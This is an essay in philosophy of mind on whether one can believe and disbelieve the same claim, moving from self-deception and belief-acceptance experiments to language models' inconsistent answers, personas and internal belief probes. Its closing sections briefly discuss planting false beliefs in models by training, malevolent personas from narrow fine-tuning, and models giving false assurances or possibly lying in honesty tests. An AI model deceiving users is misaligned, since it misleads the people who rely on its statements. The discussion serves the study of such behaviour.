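On this reading, which seems right, the volunteers had one false belief and a motive, and we need not suppose that they had even an outweighed inclination to believe that they had tried. One could test this reading by measuring how much the result reassured them, since someone who believes that she held on longer on purpose has no reason to think her heart is healthy. Suppose the experimenters offered everyone a free heart scan afterwards. If the people who denied trying had only the false belief, they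 should turn down the scan about as often as people whose tolerance had changed on its own. If they also believed that they had tried, more of them might say they felt reassured but still book the scan.

### One false belief and a doctor's farewell letters

Mele thinks most self-deception works in roughly this way. On his account, a person deceives herself if her wishes bias how she treats the evidence and so lead her to a false belief when the evidence she has supports the opposite, even if she never believed the truth.

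Mele supports this with a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than the others. When the article described a fairly minor danger, the women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as the rest. The simplest explanation is that the threatened women read the article more critically or less carefully, without first believing it and then talking themselves out of it. But Kunda asked only how convinced people were, on a six-point scale, and a person with two opposed beliefs would still have had to give a single answer. The study therefore supports Mele's account of how people acquire biased beliefs, but it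 can't show that they don't also hold the opposite belief.

Mele suggests that a self-deceived husband who insists that his wife is faithful, but acts as if he distrusts her, may believe both that she is faithful and that there is a significant chance he is wrong. He can suspect that she is having an affair without believing it.

Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, argues that this does not explain enough. He uses Amélie Rorty's example of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who ignores symptoms in herself that any medical student would recognise. She avoids talking about her health. But she draws up a detailed will, although she is young and not rich, and writes unusually affectionate letters to distant relatives, in which she hints at goodbye and urges them to visit soon. On Mele's account, she believes both that she doesn't have cancer and that there is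 a significant chance she does.

Porcher considers two readings of the suspicion. If it is a separate kind of attitude, which can override her belief and guide what she does, Mele's explanation is less simple than it looked. If it is just a lack of certainty, she has one belief, that she is healthy, and her confidence in it varies between 0.5 and 1. Porcher thinks the will and the letters show more confidence that she is dying than this range allows. But if her confidence that she is healthy sometimes falls below 0.5, she does not steadily believe that she is healthy either. He concludes that it isn't accurate to say she believes either claim, and favours describing her as in between.

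The will is weaker evidence than Porcher supposes. Suppose that making a will is 1 unit of trouble for Androvna, and that dying without one would cause her family 10 units. The will is then worth making if she thinks her chance of dying soon is above 10 per cent, so she could be 80 per cent confident that she was well and still sensibly make one. People insure their houses without believing that the houses will burn down. The letters are harder to explain, because few people say goodbye to their relatives over a danger they think they will probably escape. Porcher also cites Paul Noordhof, who doubts that she would go on believing she was healthy for long if she consciously recognised a significant chance that she was ill.

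Several choices with different stakes would test Mele's explanation better than a single choice. If Androvna has a single degree of confidence that she is healthy, all her choices should roughly fit it. Suppose that in one afternoon she gave away savings as though she were 90 per cent sure of dying within the year, and signed a five-year lease as though she were 90 per cent sure of surviving it. No single degree of confidence would fit both choices unless it changed very quickly. That would favour two beliefs or an in-between state over a belief with a doubt.

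### When an old theory slows people down

Conflict can also arise without wishes, between scientific theories and the intuitive theories that people form as children. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked adults who had studied science to judge statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth", are true in both kinds of theory. Others, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun", are true in science but false in the intuitive theory. People were slower and less accurate when the two theories disagreed.

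This suggests that learning the scientific theory does not remove everything that inclined people towards the intuitive one. The result supports an outweighed inclination over a single unopposed belief. But a second stored belief could also slow people down, so the result doesn't favour the inclination over that explanation. The mistakes also don't show that anyone accepted and rejected a statement at once, because someone in a hurry may answer from the old theory on one occasion and the new theory on the next.

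Testing people on new problems might distinguish these two possibilities. If people still believe the intuitive theory, they should sometimes reason from it and get unfamiliar questions wrong. If they only have an inclination to answer "false" to certain familiar sentences, their mistakes should be limited to those sentences and similar ones.

In *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, Tarnowski uses another well-known experiment as evidence of contradictory beliefs. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, and to rank four possible results from most likely (1) to least likely (4). On average, the participants ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" (2.2) as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set" (2.7). But Borg can't lose the first set and win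 the match without losing the first set, so the combined result can't be more likely.

Tarnowski points out that most people who make this mistake know the basic rules of probability. If so, their beliefs conflict, but they may never have put them together, like Armstrong's person who hasn't noticed that two claims are equivalent. The study is better evidence for this mild kind of inconsistency between two beliefs than for accepting and rejecting the same proposition. To test for that, one could ask people whether Borg could lose the first set and win the match *without* losing the first set, and then let them change their rankings. Those who saw the problem and still kept their ranking would be much better candidates for both accepting and rejecting one proposition.

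### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

A more radical idea is that people believe every claim they understand, at least for a moment. If so, a person can't wonder whether the ice is thin without believing that it is. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) take this idea from Spinoza and contrast it with Descartes's view that people first understand a claim and only then accept or reject it.

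The two views differ about how memory records whether a claim is true. On the Cartesian model, as *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* explains it, a claim in memory can have a "true" tag, a "false" tag or no tag. On the Spinozan model, only claims that a person has rejected get a tag, so a claim she hasn't checked looks the same as one she has found true. The Spinozan model therefore predicts that if something interrupts her before she can tag a false claim, she will go on treating it as true, but that interruption won't cause mistakes about true claims.

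Gilbert and his colleagues told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words. The students read sentences containing invented words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most sentences, the computer displayed the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded just after this word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as possible. Later they had to say whether each sentence was true, was false, had appeared without any information about its truth, or had never appeared. The table gives their answers as percentages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

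| Sentence | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no interruption | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| True, interrupted | 58 | 17 | 25 |
| False, no interruption | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| False, interrupted | 33 | 35 | 32 |

As the Spinozan model predicts, the interruption hardly affected answers about the true sentences, but correct answers about the false ones fell from 55 to 35 per cent. However, "true" answers about the false sentences rose by only 12 points, from 21 to 33 per cent, and the other 8 points went to neither "true" nor "false". The rise also narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.067), and each student saw only two interrupted false sentences. The result supports an asymmetry between accepting and rejecting, but it is not strong evidence that people believed the interrupted falsehoods.

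The experiment also doesn't show that anyone had two opposed attitudes. A student who wrongly remembers that a twyrin is a doctor seems to have only one, false belief. To find a conflict, the experimenters would need students who could still report that the sentence was false but relied on it anyway, perhaps by expecting a twyrin to work in a hospital.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether false information affects decisions as well as memory. In the version Mandelbaum describes in *Thinking is Believing* (2014), people read reports of two crimes as the text moved across a screen, with true details in black and false ones in red. Half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

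| Participants | False details made the crime seem less serious | False details made it seem more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 6 years | 7 years |
| Reading and watching for 5s | 5 years | 11 years |

The false details made a large difference only to the people who were also watching for 5s. These people did more than misremember the details, because they used them in deciding how long a sentence to give. But they may simply have thought the details were true, which would again be a single false belief. Asking them afterwards which details had been in red would help. Someone who correctly identified a detail as false but still gave a longer sentence because of it would be a better candidate for both believing and disbelieving it.

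### Bogus scores

Mandelbaum uses these and other results to argue that people believe whatever they think of, even when they know it is false. Rejecting a claim takes effort, and in his view it usually adds a second, stronger belief without removing the first. Someone who considers the claim that dogs are made of paper therefore believes it, and then also comes to believe, much more strongly, that they are not. She reports only the second belief because people learn what they believe by working out what it would be reasonable for them to believe, rather than by looking inwards.

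His best evidence comes from studies in which people know that the information they are given is false. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants tried to pick the real suicide note in each of 25 pairs. The experimenters gave them invented scores, such as 24 or 7 right, and then told them the scores were made up. People with high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and people with low scores still thought they were worse. Daniel Wegner and colleagues repeated the study but warned people about the scores before they started, and the scores still affected how people rated themselves.

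Strikingly, the warning didn't help. The participants know that the score of 24 was invented, and they still believe that they are good at spotting real notes. These two claims are consistent, since someone with a made-up score might happen to be good at the task. The study shows that the participants have a poorly supported belief, but not that they also disbelieve it. A closer test would use a claim that people reject outright, and check whether they draw conclusions from it while still rejecting it.

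*Illusory implications* reports three preregistered experiments that come closer to such a test. In passing, people read that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, and this affected their later ratings of whether it took place during the two world wars. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because what people had read could make an implication seem either more or less true, depending on what followed from it. The experiments are good evidence that claims people have merely come across can serve as premises. They would be evidence of two opposed attitudes only if people had also rejected the premise. One could test this by having people mark the premise as false first and seeing whether it still affected their ratings.

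There is also a question about what Mandelbaum means by "belief". He says that beliefs come in degrees, and that merely thinking of a claim raises a person's confidence in it enough to generally affect behaviour, but he leaves the exact level to further research. His example is Fred, a slim man who used to worry that he had a beer gut. Fred's friends convince him that he doesn't, and he sincerely says so, but he still looks sideways in mirrors, buys baggy shirts and hesitates over the fried chicken. Mandelbaum says that Fred believes both that he has a beer gut and that he doesn't, and that the belief he denies is the stronger.

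A defender of the on-balance view could say that Fred has strong inclinations each way. On that view he can't have both beliefs, but he still has everything Mandelbaum uses to explain his behaviour. The two views are even closer in the case of the paper dogs, because a belief too weak to affect anything a person does is hard to distinguish from an inclination that her other beliefs outweigh. The difference would matter if Fred drew conclusions from the idea that he had a beer gut, for example that he must have gained weight since last summer, and made plans based on them. He shouldn't be able to use an inclination as a premise if it never amounted to a belief.

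### Falsehoods that tell people something

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that Gilbert's sentences were unusually hard to reject. A student who is told that a twyrin is *not* a doctor learns almost nothing, since it could be anything else. She learns more if she is told that someone does not own a television, because most people do, and she can remember him as unusual without having to store "owns a television" with a tag marking it false.

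In one experiment, 20 students saw faces with statements about each person, marked as true or false. Sometimes a tone interrupted them, and they had to identify it as high or low. For statements that were uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", the interruption made students worse at remembering which ones were false, as Gilbert had found. But it had no such effect for statements that were informative when false.

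Mandelbaum replies that the students probably thought longer about someone without a television, and so remembered him better. He may be right, but then memory mistakes are a poor measure of belief in Gilbert's experiments too. If students remember interesting falsehoods better, their failure to remember a dull one may not show that they believed it.

Mandelbaum also argues that a person has to consider a claim before she can tell whether its falsity would be informative. If she can do this without believing the claim, she should be able to consider *any* claim without believing it, and he finds it odd that she would then mark only the uninformative falsehoods as true. But Hasson and his colleagues do not need to say that she marks them as true. She may understand both kinds of claim without believing them, and later remember the words of an uninformative falsehood but forget that it was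 false.

Their second experiment did not rely on people's memory of what was true. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. People recognise words faster when something has just brought them to mind. For words that fitted the statement, such as "optimist", the average times were:

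- 626 milliseconds when the students knew that the statement was true
- 698 milliseconds when they did not yet know whether it was true
- 721 milliseconds when they knew that it was false

When the students had not yet learned whether a statement was true, their response times were much closer to those for false statements than to those for true ones. If they had automatically believed these statements, one would expect them to have been as quick as they were after true ones. This counts against Mandelbaum's view, but not decisively, since he could say that they believed the statements weakly. The experiment also didn't include unrelated statements for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the unverified and false statements made "optimist" any easier to recognise.

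The experiment gives no sign that students who knew a statement was false also believed it. They may still have had a weak inclination to believe it, which the missing comparison would help to detect. Distinguishing that inclination from a weak belief would again require checking whether the students used the statement as a premise.

Later research is divided. In an exploratory analysis, *Processing of veracity cues* found that people mistook sentences marked false for true ones more often than the reverse, as the Spinozan model predicts. But Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, point out that most of the support for the model comes from experiments with invented facts, which people have no relevant knowledge to help them reject. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* reviews evidence that people can also reject information spontaneously. So even if people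 do tend to accept invented claims, such as those about twyrins, it doesn't follow that they briefly believe claims that contradict what they know, such as that dogs are made of paper.

### The man who said he was dead

People with delusions sometimes hold on to a belief despite overwhelming evidence, yet do little to act on it. Cotard's delusion is a rare condition in which patients may say that they are dead, have no internal organs or do not exist. Tarnowski's patient who saw that his claim to be dead defied logic, but could not give it up, had this delusion. Nishio and Mori described his case in 2012. He first told his doctor that he guessed he was dead, and asked for the doctor's opinion. Later he became more certain and said, "You are walking with a dead man". He was not depressed or frightened when he talked about it. He planned to collect his death certificate from the doctor and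 take it to the city office early the following week.

This plan partly fits the delusion, since he thought somebody had to register his death. But it also requires him to walk to an office and hand over a form.

Tarnowski thinks the man believes that he is dead, that he speaks, and that the dead cannot speak. If so, Bruce was wrong to say that nobody can hold beliefs they recognize as incompatible. One objection is that the man may mean something unusual by "dead". But another Cotard patient Tarnowski mentions knew from seeing her grandmother's body that dead people have closed eyes and do not move, so at least some patients seem to know the ordinary meaning.

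The case is stronger evidence of inconsistent beliefs than the laboratory studies are, because the conflict persists after the man has noticed it. It is less clear that he both believes and disbelieves the single claim that he is dead. His failure to act dead is weak evidence that he disbelieves it, because it is hard to say what acting dead would involve. His plans would be better evidence. If he insisted that he was dead but paid next year's rent and booked a dentist for the spring, and gave sensible reasons for doing so, he would be relying on the belief that he was alive. If he paid the rent only because he always had, that might be just habit.

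## What do these accounts say about AI systems whose outputs conflict?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise similar questions. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next likely word, and they write an answer by doing this repeatedly. Suppose someone gives a language model a description of a frozen lake that includes recent temperatures, the colour of the ice and a warning sign. She asks "Is the ice on this lake thin?" 100 times, in a new conversation each time, and gets 70 yeses and 30 noes. Then she rewords the question as "Would it be accurate to call the ice on this lake thin?", asks that 100 times, and gets 30 yeses and 70 noes.

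The 30 noes in the first batch may not reflect any conflict about the ice. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7, about 70 answers in 100 will be "yes", even though the language model starts in the same state each time. With the randomness turned down to zero, the program always picks the most probable word. As long as the answers were one word long, the answer would then be "yes" every time for the first wording and "no" every time for the second, so the only disagreement left would be between the two wordings.

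A probability of 0.7 for the word "yes" is also different from a credence of 0.7 that the ice is thin. A person who was 70 per cent confident would say "probably" each time, rather than deny it three times out of ten.

### Two hundred answers about the ice

To apply the on-balance view, we can treat the language model's answers as a rough guide to the strength of its inclinations. The first wording gives 7 for and 3 against, a surplus of 4. With a threshold of 2, that counts as believing that the ice is thin. The second wording gives 3 for and 7 against, a surplus of −4, which counts as disbelief. Both batches together give 10 for and 10 against, which counts as withholding judgment. The view doesn't settle which circumstances to include, and the skater by the fire and on the lake raised the same problem.

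Rewording a question may also change the answers for a reason unrelated to ice. Perhaps the language model answers "no" more often to any question that begins "Would it be accurate". One could check by asking whether it would be accurate to call Paris a French city. If the wording produces extra noes there too, the effect looks like a bias in answering, and we should allow for it before deciding what the language model believes about the lake.

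Schwitzgebel's account suggests that the language model is in between believing that the ice is thin and not believing it. The model might also be in between because it lacks conscious experiences, such as surprise, which his stereotypes include. Nobody knows whether language models have such experiences. If they don't, even a model that gave 200 consistent answers would lack a whole group of the dispositions that go with belief.

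A representationalist would want to know what produces the 200 answers, which are compatible with three possibilities. The language model might form one representation of the ice as thin, which the second wording doesn't activate. It might form two opposed representations, one for each wording. Or it might only associate certain phrases with certain answers, and represent nothing about the ice.

An interpretationist looks for the description that best predicts the answers.

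| Description of the language model | Answers it predicts correctly, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| It believes that the ice is thin and says so | 100 |
| It believes that the ice is not thin and says so | 100 |
| It believes that the ice is thin when asked the first way, and that it isn't when asked the second way | 140 |

The last description does best, but it only repeats the pattern it is meant to explain. It doesn't help predict how the language model would respond to a third wording, or whether it would advise someone to skate. To do better, an interpreter needs many kinds of response to the same question, and a way to test whether one belief could explain them all.

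### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, designed a test of this kind. They treat a language model's degree of belief as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly but can infer from several responses, as a teacher infers ability from a set of marks. If a single number accounts for all the responses about a case, researchers should be able to infer it from some of them and use it to predict the rest.

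Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game of Werewolf, where players have secret roles, it was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it was which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. For every case, they collected sixteen responses, each with reasoning before the answer.

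| Kind of response | How many | Example from the medical cases |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical probability | 1 | The chance that the patient has the disease |
| A choice among five levels of likelihood | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| A plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| A decision with a stated cut-off | 4 | Screen if the chance is at least 20 per cent |
| A decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
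| A bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The examples in the last three rows are the same decision in different words. If *p* is the chance of disease, the bet gains an average of 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.2, the cut-off in the other version. So the prompts test for the kind of reversal that the lake question produced. They also supply the goal needed to infer a belief from a decision under a dispositional theory.

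Smolin and Wilder call the latent number *z*. It lies between 0 and 1, and for a yes-or-no decision *j* they link it to the response by the formula

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. β<sub>*j*</sub> is always positive, so a higher *z* makes "yes" more likely. A larger β<sub>*j*</sub> makes the answers switch more sharply from "no" to "yes" as *z* rises. The two constants together determine the tipping point, the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. For example, if the tipping point is 0.2 and β<sub>*j*</sub> is 2, the chance of a "yes" is about 16 per cent when *z* is 0.1 and 94 per cent when it is 0.5.

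The formula needs to be this simple because, with a complicated enough rule for turning *z* into answers, one number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would show nothing. Smolin and Wilder also tie *z* to the language model's reported probability, which equals *z* on average.

They estimated the constants from some of the cases and set others aside for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood responses and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood responses. The score was the fraction of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

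The most capable language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, although Smolin and Wilder report scores above 0.90 in their introduction. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. Weaker models scored much lower, and their answers tended to rise only loosely with *z*, while the strongest models almost always answered "no" below a threshold value of *z* and "yes" above it. For the strongest models, the formula also worked on versions of the decision, and on whole domains, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants.

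A single *z* can also produce contradictory answers, because each wording has its own tipping point. Suppose the language model's *z* for thin ice is 0.5, β is 1, and the tipping points for the two wordings are 0.3 and 0.7. The formula then predicts 70 yeses to the first wording and 30 to the second. But a *z* of 0.7 with tipping points of 0.5 and about 0.84 predicts the same answers, so we can't work out *z* from one lake. With 500 lakes, we could see whether the second wording always takes more evidence to produce a "yes", or whether the answers reverse unpredictably.

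Smolin and Wilder found the more orderly pattern in weaker language models, which often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. In the strongest models, the tipping points were close to those in the instructions, and such effects largely disappeared. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but that these don't work like probabilities. This seems a fair reading where the bias is regular, but there is less reason to talk of a degree of belief where the answers are just noisy.

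### Would a second number help?

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one. They fitted this version to all nine language models in all three domains and predicted each response from the other fifteen. The predictions were almost exactly as good as before. Replacing the formula with a more flexible curve made no detectable difference either.

This is some evidence against a division like the one between the skater's speech and her movement. If a language model had one view guiding its reported probabilities and another guiding its decisions, a second number should have improved the predictions. It didn't, even for the weaker models, so their inconsistency looks more like noise and bias than a second, organised opinion.

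A further check supports the same conclusion. If, among patients with the same *z*, those a language model recommended for screening had the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions would be drawing on information missing from *z*, much as a skater's movements might reflect a danger she never mentioned. Smolin and Wilder found very little such information in the decisions of the capable language models, less than 5 per cent on their measure.

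However, the test could not have distinguished being torn from being indifferent, because that difference shows up when the evidence changes, and the information about each patient stayed the same in these experiments. One could extend the test with two patients for whom *z* is 0.2, one with a long profile full of conflicting signs and one with an almost empty profile. If adding the same blood test result to both profiles moved one estimate much further than the other, a single number would not be enough to predict how the language model responds to evidence.

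The study is also limited because every unknown had only two possible answers, every decision was a single written reply, and nobody screened any patients as a result. Smolin and Wilder dropped cases in which any of the sixteen responses was unreadable, which left only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one of the weaker language models.

Even a perfect score would not show that a language model has beliefs. A hospital's risk calculator could calculate a single probability from a patient's age and blood pressure, report it, and compare it with each cut-off. It would be more consistent than any of the nine language models, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. An interpretationist might count the results as evidence of belief,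 but a representationalist would still want to know what produced them. *z* is also a degree of belief, so deriving belief and disbelief from it requires a threshold, with the difficulties that thresholds bring.

### Who would hold the belief?

The skater is one person, but it is less clear what counts as one believer when a language model gives 200 answers in 200 conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to avoid assuming that there is a believer in the full sense. He argues that a virtual entity belonging to one conversation has these quasi-beliefs, rather than the trained model or the hardware.

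*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. The trained model is a mathematical function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is no better a candidate for having the beliefs, because one computer can handle many conversations at once, and successive parts of a single conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which is real although no single computer contains it.

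Jonathan Birch argues that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer, because the steps are connected only by the written transcript and by the same model, or a similar one, reading it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues against him. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a language model also draws on internal records of the earlier words. They report an example in which Anthropic's language model Claude was completing a rhyme for "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the new line, when the word was not yet in the transcript, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

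Beckmann and Butlin also consider personas, the stable characters that language models take on, such as the helpful assistant that companies train them to be. A persona might be a separate believer in each conversation or a single believer across many. The choice affects where the conflict about the ice lies. The table covers the case where the assistant persona gives all 200 answers.

| Who holds the belief | Believers behind the 200 answers | Where the conflict lies |
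|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 1 | Within one believer |
| The conversation | 200 | Between believers |
| The persona in one conversation | 200 | Between believers |
| The persona across all conversations | 1 | Within one believer |

If each conversation is a separate believer, the 200 answers don't show that anyone believes and disbelieves the same thing, just as a poll of 200 people wouldn't. But the 100 conversations that start with the same wording are in the same state before the program answers. They differ only after it has picked a word, which then becomes part of the text that shapes the rest of the conversation.

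In their branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two language models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

Suppose one branch of a language model's reasoning focuses on the warning sign and leads to a 0.8 probability that the ice is thin and advice not to skate. Another focuses on the cold nights and leads to a probability of 0.3 and advice to cross. Someone who took the probability from one branch and the advice from the other would think that the model's words and decisions conflicted, even though each branch was consistent. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected all sixteen responses after each of 20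 pieces of reasoning. Responses from the same branch generally predicted one another better than responses from different branches did, sometimes much better. But responses from different branches still predicted one another to some extent, so the branches were not like unrelated believers.

Branching doesn't prove that there are several believers. A person who considered the question on five different days might also reach five conclusions, and we would say that she kept changing her mind. The branches have no such order, because each starts from the same point without information from the others, so "changed its mind" describes their differences poorly.

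However, splitting the believer can make the exclusion claim too easy to defend. If every conflicting answer gets its own believer, nothing could ever believe and disbelieve the same thing. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman favour dividing a system into believers whose behaviour we can predict from simple, coherent sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing it into too many. On that approach, a difference between two answers is not enough to justify adding a believer, which should also help to predict many other answers.

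A change of persona sometimes passes this test. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a conversation that gradually pushes a language model, Qwen3 32B, away from its usual assistant persona until it describes itself as conscious. They altered its internal records of its own earlier replies, leaving the transcript as it was, and then asked "Who are you?" ten times. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a "language model" every time with it. Its answers to questions about experience, morality and safety shifted too. If the conversation is the believer, its beliefs about itself changed as it went on. If the persona is the believer, one believer replaced another. In either case, no believer both believes and disbelieves the same proposition at the same time.

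### Can internal states settle which answer counts?

Researchers can record and change every internal state of a language model, which they can't do with a skater. If they could find the state that amounts to the model's belief about the ice, they could perhaps ignore any answers that didn't match it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state a representation of belief:

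- **Accuracy.** It should generally match the truth on subjects that the language model knows about.
- **Coherence.** It should treat related claims consistently, for instance by not marking both a claim and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects, so that what marks a claim about ice as true also marks a claim about history as true.
- **Use.** It should affect what the language model goes on to do.

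They hold that accuracy is not enough by itself, and neither is coherence, since many internal patterns could be roughly coherent. Coherence and uniformity also come in degrees. If every belief representation had to be perfectly coherent, no system could represent two contradictory beliefs, and the exclusion claim would be true by definition. If coherence can be partial, a language model could meet the conditions even if its representations, though usually consistent, conflict about the lake.

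Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a simple program trained to tell true statements from false ones using only a language model's internal states. A successful probe may have detected what the model accepts, or something else that tends to go with truth. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) mention this risk of confusing conviction with correctness in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They tried to avoid it by measuring how strongly two competing answers were present while a model was reasoning.

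For example, a prompt might claim that George Auriol worked in London and then ask where he worked, when the language model has already shown that it knows the answer is Paris. At many points in the model's reasoning, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues copied an internal state into a separate run of the same model, replacing the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. They scored London the same way and subtracted its score from Paris's. The table gives the median difference across 300 questions for two language models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A positive number means the known answer was ahead.

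| What the prompt did | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Only asked the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentioned the wrong answer without asserting it | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Asserted the wrong answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributed it to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributed it to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The result is a net value much like N, except that it comes from inside the system. The two scores also tended to move in opposite directions, roughly as one would expect from Bruce's turning wheel. The sign of the difference usually matched the final answer. When the researchers strengthened the losing answer inside the language model, the model's preference moved towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. But any such movement counted as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same.

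Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call both competing representations beliefs, but "inclination" seems a better word, at least for the losing one. Merely mentioning a wrong answer lowered the score, and a language model has to represent London even to reject it. As Schwitzgebel argues, having a representation isn't enough for believing it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a similar doubt about whether tools for examining internal states can show that a state plays the role of a belief.

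Internal states might help us interpret role-play. Beckmann and Butlin report a 2026 finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that language models can play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stay largely the same. If a model playing a nineteenth-century skater says that nobody will ever walk on the Moon, but its internal states still represent the Moon landings as real, that is a good reason to treat the statement as part of the act.

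Deeper changes of persona are harder cases. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave malevolently in general, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that this changes its representations of truth more widely. Beckmann and Butlin also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the internal direction separating true claims from false ones depended on the persona. If the assistant and the malevolent persona disagree about the ice, a measure based on this direction may support each persona's statement while that persona is active. It would then show that each statement was, in a sense, sincere, but not which one expressed the belief of the model as a whole.

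### Planting a belief to see what it looks like

Researchers could check their measures of belief more easily on a language model whose beliefs they already knew. They could try to make one by writing many documents set in a fictional world where some false claim is true, then training a model on them. The documents might say, for instance, that the ice on a particular lake never thins before April.

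*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) cites a study by Slocum and colleagues from the same year, in which the training did not always give a language model the intended belief and was more likely to fail when the claim was implausible. Researchers therefore have to check whether the training has worked by examining the model's answers and internal states, as they would for any other belief.

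Slocum and colleagues tested how well an implanted claim survived challenges and carried over to new situations. This resembles the test for people, which is whether they use a claim as a premise. A language model that had only learned to repeat the sentence about the lake might still tell a visitor in March to check the ice. One that had taken in the claim would say there was no need, and would plan a skating party for March. If a model did some of these things and not others, we would still have to ask whether it believed the claim, even though we knew exactly what it had been trained on.

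### Which statement is the lie?

The same uncertainty makes it hard to say when a language model is lying. On one common definition, to lie is to state something one believes to be false. Suppose a language model says in one conversation that the ice is thin. In another, its instructions begin "You are the manager of a skating business", and it tells a customer that the ice is safe. A researcher who calls the second answer a lie because it contradicts the first is assuming, as Smith and colleagues argue, that the model had the same belief in both conversations.

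Smith and colleagues' own experiments suggest that it may not. When they told Google's Gemini that it was a different language model, Qwen, it kept up that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so it doesn't seem to have been just playing a part as instructed. They conclude that the prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself. This is plausible, since a language model has little evidence about its identity apart from what people tell it. The same conclusion would be harder to accept if a prompt had made Gemini say that Paris was in Spain.

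Other false statements look like fiction. MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring language models' honesty, includes one in which a secret agent must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. After scenarios from this set, the model almost always identified itself correctly again when told "You can stop roleplaying now". There are therefore at least four ways to describe the skating manager's answer.

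| Description | What the language model believes in the second conversation | Is the answer a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| It is deceiving the customer | The ice is thin | Yes |
| The prompt changed its belief | The ice is safe | No |
| It is playing a character | The ice is thin, or nothing definite | Doubtful |
| It learned to give this answer in response to a cue | Unclear | Doubtful |

Further questions can often help to decide between them. But questioning is least reliable in the most important case, when a language model is trying to keep up a lie, because the model might answer the further questions falsely too.

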